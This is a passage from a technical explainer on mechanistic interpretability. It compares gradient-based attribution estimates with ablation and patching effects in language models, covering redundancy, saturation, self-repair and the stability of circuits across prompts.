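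Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They kept cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the output, and where the head contained one of the most influential 1% of weights. Every input had such cases, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Lowering the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each alone. This result follows from the derivation for cases selected in this way, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how often it causes something important to be missed. The counts also depend on thresholds that Edin and colleagues chose for convenience.

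### A gradient that estimates joint removal

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes only the backward pass. At each attention softmax, it divides the scores by a temperature of 2 and uses the resulting weights to compute the gradient. The flatter weights give more influence to positions that receive almost no attention, so the differences between positions no longer vanish from the formula. GIM also uses relevance patching's normalisation and halving rules.

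To see the effect of the softmax rule numerically, let the three scores be 6, 6 and 0, with values 1, 1 and 0 as before. The weights are 0.499, 0.499 and 0.001, and the flattened weights are 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The table compares estimates of how the output changes when one or both of the large scores fall to 0.

| | One score lowered | Both scores lowered |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.001 | −0.332 |
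| Ordinary gradient | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| Gradient with flattened weights | −0.071 | −0.142 |

The flattened weights recover a good part of the effect for both scores together, which the ordinary gradient almost entirely misses, but they overestimate the true change for one score by a factor of nearly 60.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which builds circuits of increasing size from each method's scores and measures their faithfulness. On one of its two measures, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit that leaves out suppressing components can outperform the full model.

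GIM scored higher than real patches of single edges in two of the three cases where both have results. It scored 2.02 to 1.21 on IOI with Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 2.47 to 0.85 on multiple-choice questions with the same model. On IOI with GPT-2 small, the real patches scored slightly higher, 2.30 to 2.24. So measuring each edge's separate effect exactly is not always the best way to find which edges work together as a circuit.

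The benchmark's other measure is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, using only the size of each score. GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07 on this measure, and EAP scored 0.08. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM does better on the first measure because it better separates components that support the answer from those that oppose it. They also object that the distance measure gives a method a worse score for correctly identifying opposing components.

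Zhang and Wang later tested GIM as an estimate of single-head patching and found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For the five most important heads, GIM raised the error from 18.1% to 54.7% on GPT-2 small's IOI task and from 19.8% to 30.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where the error fell from 44.1% to 41.4%. The result also depends on which heads are chosen. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

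These results are compatible with the benchmark gains because the two tests remove different things. Zhang and Wang change one head, so the rest of the model can compensate. The benchmark replaces every edge outside the circuit at once, so an edge's substitutes may be missing too. In the three-position example, the same change to the gradient makes the estimate more accurate for joint removal and less accurate for single removal. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the joint effect is the right target when a perturbation alters several interacting scores, and the individual effect is the right target when it alters only one. GIM always assumes the first case, an assumption they call naive.

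It is also unclear how much of the benchmark gain comes from handling redundancy in attention. Edin and colleagues disabled each of GIM's three rules in turn, then used the method to rank input tokens and deleted the highest-ranked ones. For Llama 3.2 1B on yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, the average relative drop in the output was 0.69 with the full method. It was 0.68 without the softmax rule, 0.45 without the halving rule and 0.36 without the normalisation rule. The softmax rule mattered more in some other cases, but it was usually the least important of the three. They did not repeat this comparison for circuits.

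### Large gradients, small single effects

Redundant components don't always have small gradients. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort lists of three to seven integers and tested them on longer lists. Ye ranked each model's 16 attention heads and four MLPs by gradient and by the accuracy lost under mean ablation. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.27 across the ten models and was −0.18 in one of them. On an easier task, reversing a list, the average was 0.72.

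Ye measured the size of the derivative of the training loss with respect to each component's weights, which describes how strongly the loss responds to small changes in those weights. Unlike the local sensitivity used in attribution patching, this measure has no sign and doesn't account for how far an ablation moves the component's activation. The low correlation is therefore evidence against ranking components by weight gradients, a common practice in pruning, but weaker evidence about attribution patching.

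Ye calls components "Gradient Bloats" if they rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, ablating them one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye reports this as a 14-fold difference, but the ratio compares the drop from removing several components with the average drop from removing one. A test of redundancy should compare the joint drop with the sum of the individual drops.

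Ye doesn't state how many heads each joint ablation removed. Counts elsewhere in the paper average 3.5 such heads per model. With that many heads, the single losses would sum to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that. The results also vary widely between models. In one model, removing the heads individually didn't lower accuracy, but removing them together lowered it by 73 points, to zero. In another, removing the heads individually lowered accuracy by an average of 9 points each, and removing them together lowered it by only 14, less than the sum of the single losses for even two heads.

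The single effects are small partly because a component qualifies as a Bloat by ranking lower on ablation than on gradient. "Bloat" is also a misleading name for heads that the sorting models needed. When Ye removed the two most extreme Bloats, accuracy fell by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most extreme "Hidden Heroes", which rank at least six places lower by gradient than by ablation. For the Bloat heads, a large gradient was a better sign of joint importance than a small loss from single ablation.

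Ye proposes that the heads compensate for one another, but the choice of metrics could produce the same pattern without any compensation. The gradients come from a smooth loss, while the ablations are scored by whether the whole sorted list is exactly right, so removing a head changes the score only if it changes an output token. If the logit difference is 5 and three heads each contribute 2 to it, removing one head lowers the difference to 3 and the answer stays right. Removing all three lowers it to -1, which makes the answer wrong, even though the contributions are additive and the derivative of the logit difference reflects each one. Repeating the ablations with the logit difference as the metric would show whether the heads interact before the final choice of token.

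## Compensation downstream: direct effects, total effects and self-repair

Removing a component may barely change the output because later components compensate for its absence. Derivatives and intervention effects both include the later components' response, so they can match exactly without showing how much the component itself contributes. To measure that contribution, researchers have to hold the later components fixed.

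### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose a component has activation a = 1 and adds 3a to the metric M. A later component reads a and adds −2.8a, so M = 0.2a. The derivative is 0.2, and setting a to zero changes M by −0.2, so both measures make the component look unimportant. But if we set a to zero and keep the later component at its clean output of −2.8, M falls from 0.2 to −2.8, a change of −3.

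The total effect of an intervention is the change in M when later components can change in response (−0.2 in this example). The direct effect is the change in M when later components keep their clean values (−3). The indirect effect is the change in M when the component itself is left alone but later components are given the values they would take after the intervention (+2.8). The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because this example is linear, but in a real network they may not.

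The choice between a small and a finite change is separate from the choice between a direct and a total effect:

| | Later components respond | Later components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative at a = 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Effect of setting a to 0 | −0.2 | −3 |

Saturation and thresholds cause disagreement between the rows, while compensation causes it between the columns. A researcher who compares only the derivative with the ablation will miss the disagreement between columns.

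Direct effects on a logit are easy to compute. The final residual stream is a sum of contributions, so it is enough to multiply a component's output by the final matrix, with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its clean value. Kramár and colleagues point out that this method misses any component that works only through others. Components at earlier positions in the text, for example, have no direct effect on the next token.

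### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that test recall of facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the model's most likely next token. For the total effect, they replaced a layer's output with its value on other prompts, using 15 replacements for each prompt. For most prompts and layers, this ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggests. They had expected it to do at least as much, since it also deprives later layers of their input.

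To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all later layers. When they ablated layer 18 in one example, the contribution of the attention in layer 20 grew. They named this the Hydra effect. The ablation also weakened what they call erasure, in which the late MLP layers push down the logit of the most likely token.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship between a layer's direct effect and the later response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs erasing less, so the strongest correlation is not evidence that attention heads took over the lost function.

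Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small's backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model also showed compensation, and it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favor robustness.

### Self-repair in single heads

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow set. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They define self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

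Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, on the 2% of tokens where the heads' direct effects were largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and identified two that contribute to it.

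The first is normalisation. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head in the last layer with nothing downstream except normalisation,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · direct effect.

A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shrinks the stream, which makes S′ smaller than S and scales up everything that remains. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of −0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss. The size of this offset depends on the metric. For a logit difference of 3.56, the IOI average, the same rescaling restores only 0.07.

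For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% to stop extreme values from dominating the average.

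The second mechanism is anti-erasure. If an early component adds x to a logit and this causes a later neuron to add −0.7x, removing the early component also removes the −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, which neurons compensated varied with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Picking the strongest compensators also exaggerates their share, since smaller changes in many other neurons partly cancel their effect.

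### Cancellation in attribution patching

Attribution patching can in principle handle compensation, because the gradient includes paths through later components. But when a direct and an indirect effect nearly cancel, a small relative error in either becomes a large relative error in the total. In the opening example, the direct effect is −3 and the indirect effect is +2.8, so each 1% error in the indirect effect changes the total by 14%. If nonlinearities make the gradient overestimate the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is −0.06 instead of −0.2. An overestimate of 7% gives −0.004, which would put the component near the bottom of a ranking by absolute effect, and 10% gives +0.08, which has the wrong sign.

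Besides the softmax correction, AtP* from Kramár and colleagues includes a remedy for this called GradDrop, which works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and block the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, which amounts to holding the contribution at its clean value.
2. Estimate every component's effect with the modified gradient, and take absolute values.
3. Repeat for each of the model's L layers.
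4. Add up the estimates for each component and divide by L − 1. The divisor isn't L because blocking a component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the example comes from a 12-layer model, with the two components in different layers and a 7% error in the indirect effect. Blocking the later component's layer gives an estimate of 3, blocking the first component's layer gives 0, and blocking any one of the other ten layers gives 0.004. The score is 3.04/11, or about 0.28, which is large enough for the component to be noticed.

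The score is useful for deciding what to patch, but it doesn't estimate the total effect. Without any error in the gradient it would be 0.45, more than twice the true size of 0.2. It also varies with depth, and would be 0.09 in a 36-layer model with the 7% error. Even a component whose effects cancel completely gets a score of 0.27 in the 12-layer case. That is a false alarm if the goal is to find large total effects, but it is helpful if the goal is to find components whose contributions compensation hides.

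Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the MLP neurons of Pythia-12B with their prompt about Barcelona's country. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that ordinary attribution patching had most underrated. To check whether cancellation had caused the underrating, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect paths.

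GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for studying a single pair of prompts.

### Ablations as doses

An ablation compares two states, so it can't show whether a later component responds gradually or switches on at some point. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the size of the change instead. They argue that self-repair has a single explanation: later components respond in proportion to an earlier one even when the model is intact.

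They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs it judged correctly, which numbered 478 to 598. They measured the margin between the two verdicts as the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

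The dose λ describes where the core's activation lies between its clean value a and its partner's value a′. With m as the midpoint and δ = a′ − a,

a(λ) = m − λδ/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the clean value, 0 gives the midpoint, and −1 gives the partner's value. Replacing the clean value with any value v is a dose of 2(m − v)/δ. If a = 6 and a′ = 2, zero ablation is a dose of −2, and replacement with an average of 5 is a dose of 0.5. If the pair's values are closer together, such as 4.2 and 3.8, zero ablation is a dose of −20. The same ablation can therefore be much more extreme for some pairs than for others.

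For a single neuron, this is just a change of units, since every number lies on the line through a and a′. The output of a whole head or layer is a vector, and ablation usually moves it off that line. The title is therefore literally true only for components described by one number.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later direction, such as a neuron or part of an attention head's output, contributes at a given dose:

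1. Set the core to dose λ on the original prompt. On the partner prompt, set it equally far from the midpoint on the other side.
2. Record the later direction's activation on the partner prompt.
3. Insert that activation into the original run, with the core still at dose λ, and measure how far the margin falls.

The fall is the contribution E, which is positive if the direction supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. Their proposed law is

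E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ is how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the later direction, and "own" is what that direction contributes from other sources. The direction is a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive.

The later component from the opening example, which adds −2.8a, illustrates the law. If a = 1 and a′ = 0, its contribution is −2.8λ. It opposes the verdict by 2.8 in the clean run (λ = 1), contributes nothing at the midpoint (λ = 0), and supports the verdict by 2.8 at λ = −1. The component responds to a in the same way throughout. Its contribution changes sign because the core carries the opposite verdict's signal at λ = −1, and opposing that signal supports the original verdict.

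### How well the line fits

They tested 81 later directions, chosen because their output weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth or falsity. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This test doesn't show whether the response is linear, and the ratio of counterweights to relays partly reflects how they chose the directions.

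Ahmad and colleagues tested the shape by fitting lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measuring the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 91% of the variance at the new doses in Llama, 80% in Gemma, 90% in Qwen and 65% in Mistral. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range. These fits used separate values of "own" for true and false statements. With a single value for both, the prediction for Mistral was worse than guessing each direction's average.

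The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves could predict them too. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments cut the squared error by a factor of about four, and a quadratic curve cut it by a factor of about six. The responses are therefore measurably curved, though adding a quadratic term changed the slopes by less than their standard errors.

The responses level off past λ = −1. Only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines beyond that point, so the law covers only the range between the two natural values. This limits what the law implies about ordinary ablations, because a zero ablation at a dose of −2 or −20 is outside that range.

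The fixed weights also contain some information about the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes to the residual stream with the direction each later component reads from it. Slopes were steeper when the two directions were better aligned, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But alignment doesn't predict the sign of a slope, and it correlates about as well with the size of a direction's contribution in the clean run. These correlations are good evidence that the connection is built into the model, but weaker evidence for the law in particular.

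Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because removing the core's activation tends to shrink the residual stream, but replacing it with the partner's value doesn't have to.

They repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for a head already known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict, and the next steepest was −0.13. One of the other three heads had a strongly curved response, which became nearly straight when they added the suppressing head to the core.

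### Recruited by damage or there all along

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that no other component is recruited when one fails, and that ablation only releases an opposition that was always present. Rushing and Nanda discuss iterative inference, a hypothesis closer to recruitment. It holds that several heads can perform the same task, the first to perform it marks it as done, and later heads perform it only if it is still needed. In support, they found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. They also list evidence against the hypothesis, such as the apparent lack of self-repair for heads that continue repeated sequences.

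The weights are fixed during a run, so on either view a later component's response is a fixed function of its input. What matters is whether that function already has a slope at the clean value, and whether the component opposes the answer there. Suppose again that the first component adds 3a, with a = 1, and consider three possible later components:

| Later component | Its output before and after removing a | Derivative of M | Effect of halving a | Effect of removing a |
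|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing opposition, −2.8a | −2.8, then 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Gradual backup, 2.8(1 − a) | 0, then 2.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Threshold backup, ReLU(2.8 − 5.6a) | 0, then 2.8 | 3 | −1.5 | −0.2 |

Removing *a* has the same effect in every case. If the response is standing or gradual, the derivative in the intact model already includes it and correctly predicts a small effect. If the backup has a threshold, the derivative leaves it out and predicts −3, which is 15 times the actual effect. Only the first component opposes the answer in the intact model.

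The evidence suggests that real models contain more than one of these. The late MLPs in Chinchilla resemble standing opposition, but the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small do not. In the conditional co-ablation experiments, those heads together already supported the answer in the intact model, and they supported it more once the name movers were removed. The term "counterweight" covers both cases because it depends only on the slope. For example, one direction in Mistral has an "own" value of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083. By the fitted line, it supports the verdict by 0.22 in the clean run, but it still counts as a counterweight because its slope is negative.

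The dose experiments are also less able to rule out thresholds than they appear. Each contribution compares the later direction at dose λ with the same direction at the mirrored dose on the partner prompt. If the direction depends only on the core, its measured slope is the average of its slopes at those two points, which can hide a bend. For example, with a = 1 and a′ = 0, the threshold backup in the table outputs 0 at λ = ½ while its partner outputs 1.4, so E = −1.4. At every dose, E = −2.8λ, which is the same line that standing opposition produces. Any quadratic response would also give a straight line. In practice the two prompts differ in other ways, so the bends won't cancel completely, but a good linear fit doesn't establish that the response is gradual.

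Recording the later component's output on the original prompt alone, at several doses λ from 1 down to −1, would avoid this problem. The output at λ = 1 would show whether the component was already opposing the answer, and the shape of the curve would show whether its response has a threshold.

Gradients in the intact model offer a faster check. Blocking the gradient through the later component changes the derivative of M from 0.2 to 3 for standing opposition and for a gradual backup, but leaves it at 3 for a threshold backup. GradDrop already computes such blocked gradients one layer at a time. If the derivative does not change, a follow-up with larger changes to a is needed, because a component that never responds to a gives the same result as a threshold backup.

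## What a disagreement between the two measures reveals

When a derivative predicts one effect and an intervention produces another, the network may be saturated, near a threshold, or compensating for the change. The mismatch may instead come from how the effects were measured, such as using different metrics, prompts or kinds of intervention for the two numbers, or using too few prompts.

### Comparisons that do not match

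Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a component adds 2 to the difference between their logits. If the difference was 0 before, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If it was 4, the probability rises from 98.2% to 99.8%. The component changes the logit difference by the same amount in both cases, but its effect on the probability is about 25 times larger in the first. Comparing the gradient of a logit difference with interventions scored by probability therefore produces disagreements that reflect only the softmax.

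The direction of patching matters even when every patch is exact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked attention heads by the effect of patching counterfactual activations into the clean run, then by the effect of restoring clean activations in the counterfactual run. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word. On IOI it was 0.92 when the counterfactual swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. A gradient from the clean run can therefore disagree with a patch in the counterfactual run even when the linear approximation has no error.

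Gradients with respect to weights measure something different. *Weight Patching* copies one component's weights from an instruction-tuned Llama model into the base model and measures how much this restores an internal direction linked to following the instruction. Copying activations mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out neurons in early layers. *Weight Patching* argues that this difference "should not be read as inconsistency", because a head can pass on a signal that other components' weights produce.

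The proper check on a weight gradient is an exact weight patch. The top 20 heads identified by the two methods overlapped by 66% to 68%. The top 1,000 neurons overlapped by 80% in the 3-billion-parameter model but only 49% in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, computing the exact patches took about 20 days, while computing the gradients took 28 seconds.

### How much the scores vary between prompts

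Even with matching definitions, two scores can differ because each is an average over a limited sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025) measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. An edge's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. When the same effects were estimated from gradients with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

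These figures are for single prompts, and averages vary less. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to tell an important edge from an irrelevant one, but not to rank edges of similar importance, so a different sample of prompts can easily change which edges near the cutoff are included in the circuit.

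To see how much this matters for circuits, Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement. They built a circuit from each dataset with EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path between the two inputs. They compared pairs of circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

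| Model | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The average is 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The average was higher with newly generated datasets, at 0.79, but the two tests probably differ in more than the sampling. On IOI with Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits' answers differed from the model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test and on 15% in the test with new datasets.

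Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, switching how EAP-IG averages over prompts and which replacement value it uses turned a 28-edge circuit into a 10-edge one. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet each differed from the model on about 20% of prompts. Redundancy would predict that circuits with so little overlap can perform equally well, but it could also be that both circuits are incomplete and happen to fail at the same rate.

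The choice of edges was still far from random. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any of the 330 GPT-2 small circuits built for Greater-Than with varied settings, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. All their circuits come from gradient methods, so it is unclear how much more stable circuits built from exact patches would be.

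For a single component, a paired comparison is simpler. It subtracts the gradient estimate from the measured effect on each prompt, averages the differences, and bootstraps the average. If the interval includes zero, the data don't establish a consistent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so more prompts will narrow the interval but won't remove a real error.

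### Patterns of disagreement and their tests

Once the metric, prompts and intervention match, the pattern of results narrows down the cause.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative near zero, large effect | Saturation; a threshold; a hidden pathway that an unnatural value activates | Sweep the size of the change, then repeat with replacement values from matched prompts |
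| Large derivative, small effect | A slope that soon levels off or fluctuates; a backup that switches on after a large change | Sweep the change, with later components free and then held fixed |
| Opposite signs | A response that changes direction; direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel | Sweep the change, then block later layers one at a time |
| Both near zero, large joint effect | Redundancy; several small changes that together cross a threshold | Remove components together, then sweep one with the other removed |
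| Agreement that depends on the replacement value | Curvature that matters only for large shifts; unnatural activations | Compare several replacement values, including matched ones |

The response sweep appears in every row but the last because it shows what happens between the derivative's tiny change and the intervention's full one:

1. Choose fractions t of the shift, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
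2. For each t, set the component to a + tδ, rerun the rest of the network and record M.
3. Plot M against t, and draw the straight line that starts at the clean value with slope ∇M(a) · δ.
4. Find where the curve leaves the line.

If the curve stays flat and then jumps, the network has left a saturated region when the change removes the component, or crossed a threshold when the change increases it. If the curve follows the linear prediction and then bends back, something has levelled off or started to compensate. The doses that Ahmad and colleagues used form a sweep of this kind.

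Plotting each prompt before averaging can reveal jumps that the average hides. If every prompt has a sudden jump, but the jumps are spread evenly between t = 0 and t = 1, the average is a straight line. The intermediate activations can be unnatural even when both endpoints come from real inputs, so a jump in the middle may not occur on any actual input.

Méloux and colleagues created counterfactuals by adding random noise of different sizes to the token embeddings. In GPT-2 small, the similarity between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. Different components may matter for small and large disturbances.

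Taking the derivative at both ends of the change needs fewer runs. The derivative at the patched end has to come from the patched run, with everything else still clean. If the two derivatives differ, the response is curved. Multiplying their average by the change gives the exact effect when the curvature is constant, so any remaining error means that the curvature varies. Equal derivatives don't prove that the response is straight, because a step-shaped response can be equally flat at both ends.

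Researchers need to test the effect of the replacement value separately. They can keep the clean prompt fixed and patch in values from several matched prompts, then the mean and zero, comparing the linear estimate with the measured effect each time. If the two disagree only for values that no matched prompt produces, the cause may be that the patch puts the network in a state it never otherwise enters. Researchers can check this further by clamping later neurons to their natural ranges, as Liu and Chen did.

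For redundancy, remove two components separately and together, and compute the interaction term. If one group is already known, conditional co-ablation can search for its backups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues offer a diagnostic that needs no known partner:

INT = loss from patching the component in the clean run − gain from restoring it in the counterfactual run.

INT measures the interaction between the component and everything in the model that bypasses it. INT is negative when the component matters less with the rest of the model intact, as with an OR gate, and positive when the component relies on the rest, as with an AND gate. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, INT was negative for a name mover and positive for a head that steers the name movers away from the repeated name.

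Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that INT equals the component's shift times the shift of everything that bypasses it, weighted by the average curvature between the two runs. INT is therefore zero if the rest of the model is linear between those runs. When they gradually moved a head's activation towards its counterfactual value, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. INT was essentially zero everywhere in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, so benchmarks based on such models are a poor test of whether a method can handle interactions.

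### Opposite signs in a robot model

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found a clear case of opposite signs in a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and then restored the clean attention output in one layer at a time. The metric was the squared error of the predicted movement, so a negative effect means restoring the layer reduced the error.

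The correlation between gradient estimates and measured effects was 0.95 in the model GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5. When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimates for four layers of π0.5 were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35.

The squared error can't account for this, because its curve bends upwards. If the network between the layer and the predicted movement were linear, the true effect could not be below the linear estimate, so some of the nonlinearity must be inside the network. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation that only reversed directions trigger, and a sweep in those four layers could test this. Such a threshold or saturation wouldn't explain everything, because leaving out the reversed directions raises the correlation only to 0.10.

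### One network through all the tests

Real components often fit more than one row of the table. Consider a network with two components and the output

M = σ(8(a + b) − 4),

where σ is the sigmoid. In the clean run a = b = 1, so the sigmoid's input is 12 and M is almost exactly 1. The network treats a and b alike, so results for b also hold for a.

| Measurement | With a = 1 | With a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
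| Derivative for b at b = 1 | 0.00005 | 0.14 |
| Derivative for b at b = 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Effect of setting b to 0 | −0.018 | −0.964 |

In the intact network, removing b has an effect of 0.018, about 366 times what the derivative predicts. The reliability score is 4, which correctly flags the estimate as unreliable. But both numbers are small, and a researcher who ignores effects below 0.05 would discard both components.

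Removing both components causes a drop of 0.982, while removing either one alone causes a drop of only 0.018. Subtracting the single effects from the joint effect gives an interaction of −0.982 + 0.018 + 0.018 = −0.946, which shows that the components are redundant. INT gives the same number from single patches. Removing b from the clean run causes a drop of 0.018, and restoring b when both components are zero causes a gain of 0.964, so the difference is 0.018 − 0.964 = −0.946.

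With a already removed, b no longer has a substitute, yet the derivative still predicts a loss of only 0.14 when the true loss is 0.964. The remaining error comes from saturation. The derivative at b = 0 is also 0.14, so comparing the two ends wrongly suggests a straight line. A sweep shows the step between them:

| Value of b | M with a = 1 | M with a = 0 | M with a lowered together with b |
|---|---|---|---|
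| 1 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Sweeping b in the intact network leaves the output almost flat, because a alone keeps the sigmoid's input at 4 or more. With a removed, the output falls steeply around b = 0.5, where the slope reaches 2. Lowering a and b together moves the steep part to 0.25. Removing both therefore exposes the redundancy, but a sweep shows the saturation clearly only after the redundancy is gone.

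The measured effect of an intervention also depends on the replacement value. With a = 1, setting b to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.0003, setting it to 0 lowers it by 0.018, and setting it to −1 lowers it by 0.982. Setting b to −1 removes b's contribution and also cancels a's. If b is never negative on real inputs, this large effect is poor evidence of what b normally contributes.

All these disagreements disappear if the metric is the input to the sigmoid, 8(a + b) − 4. Each derivative is then 8, removing either component lowers the metric by 8, and removing both lowers it by 16, so there is no interaction. If the sigmoid only converts a logit difference into the final probability, the network adds two contributions, and the apparent redundancy and saturation come from the metric. Redundancy and saturation are real features of the mechanism if the sigmoid is a gate inside the network. Measuring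 M alone can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to find out where the sigmoid is applied.

### What the tests cannot settle

Different mechanisms can produce similar removal results. The OR gate, M = a + b − ab, gives nearly the same results as the sigmoid network, which combines redundancy with saturation. But the OR gate has only redundancy once a is fixed. With a removed, its response to b is a straight line, so the derivative predicts the effect of removing b exactly.

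A component may still matter when both measures are near zero, since it could be a dormant backup of the kind Gong and colleagues described. Restoring components in the counterfactual run helps with some cases but misses others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that it gave near-zero effects for GPT-2 heads that detect repeated names or look back one token, because those heads depend on other heads being active too.

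Removing components together can also give misleading results. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with values from prompts containing unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 3.68. It fell by more when they patched only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. The other 118 heads may lower the logit difference on their own, or their effects may depend on the state of the 26. We can't tell which from the two totals alone.

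## How tools used in safety assessments measure influence

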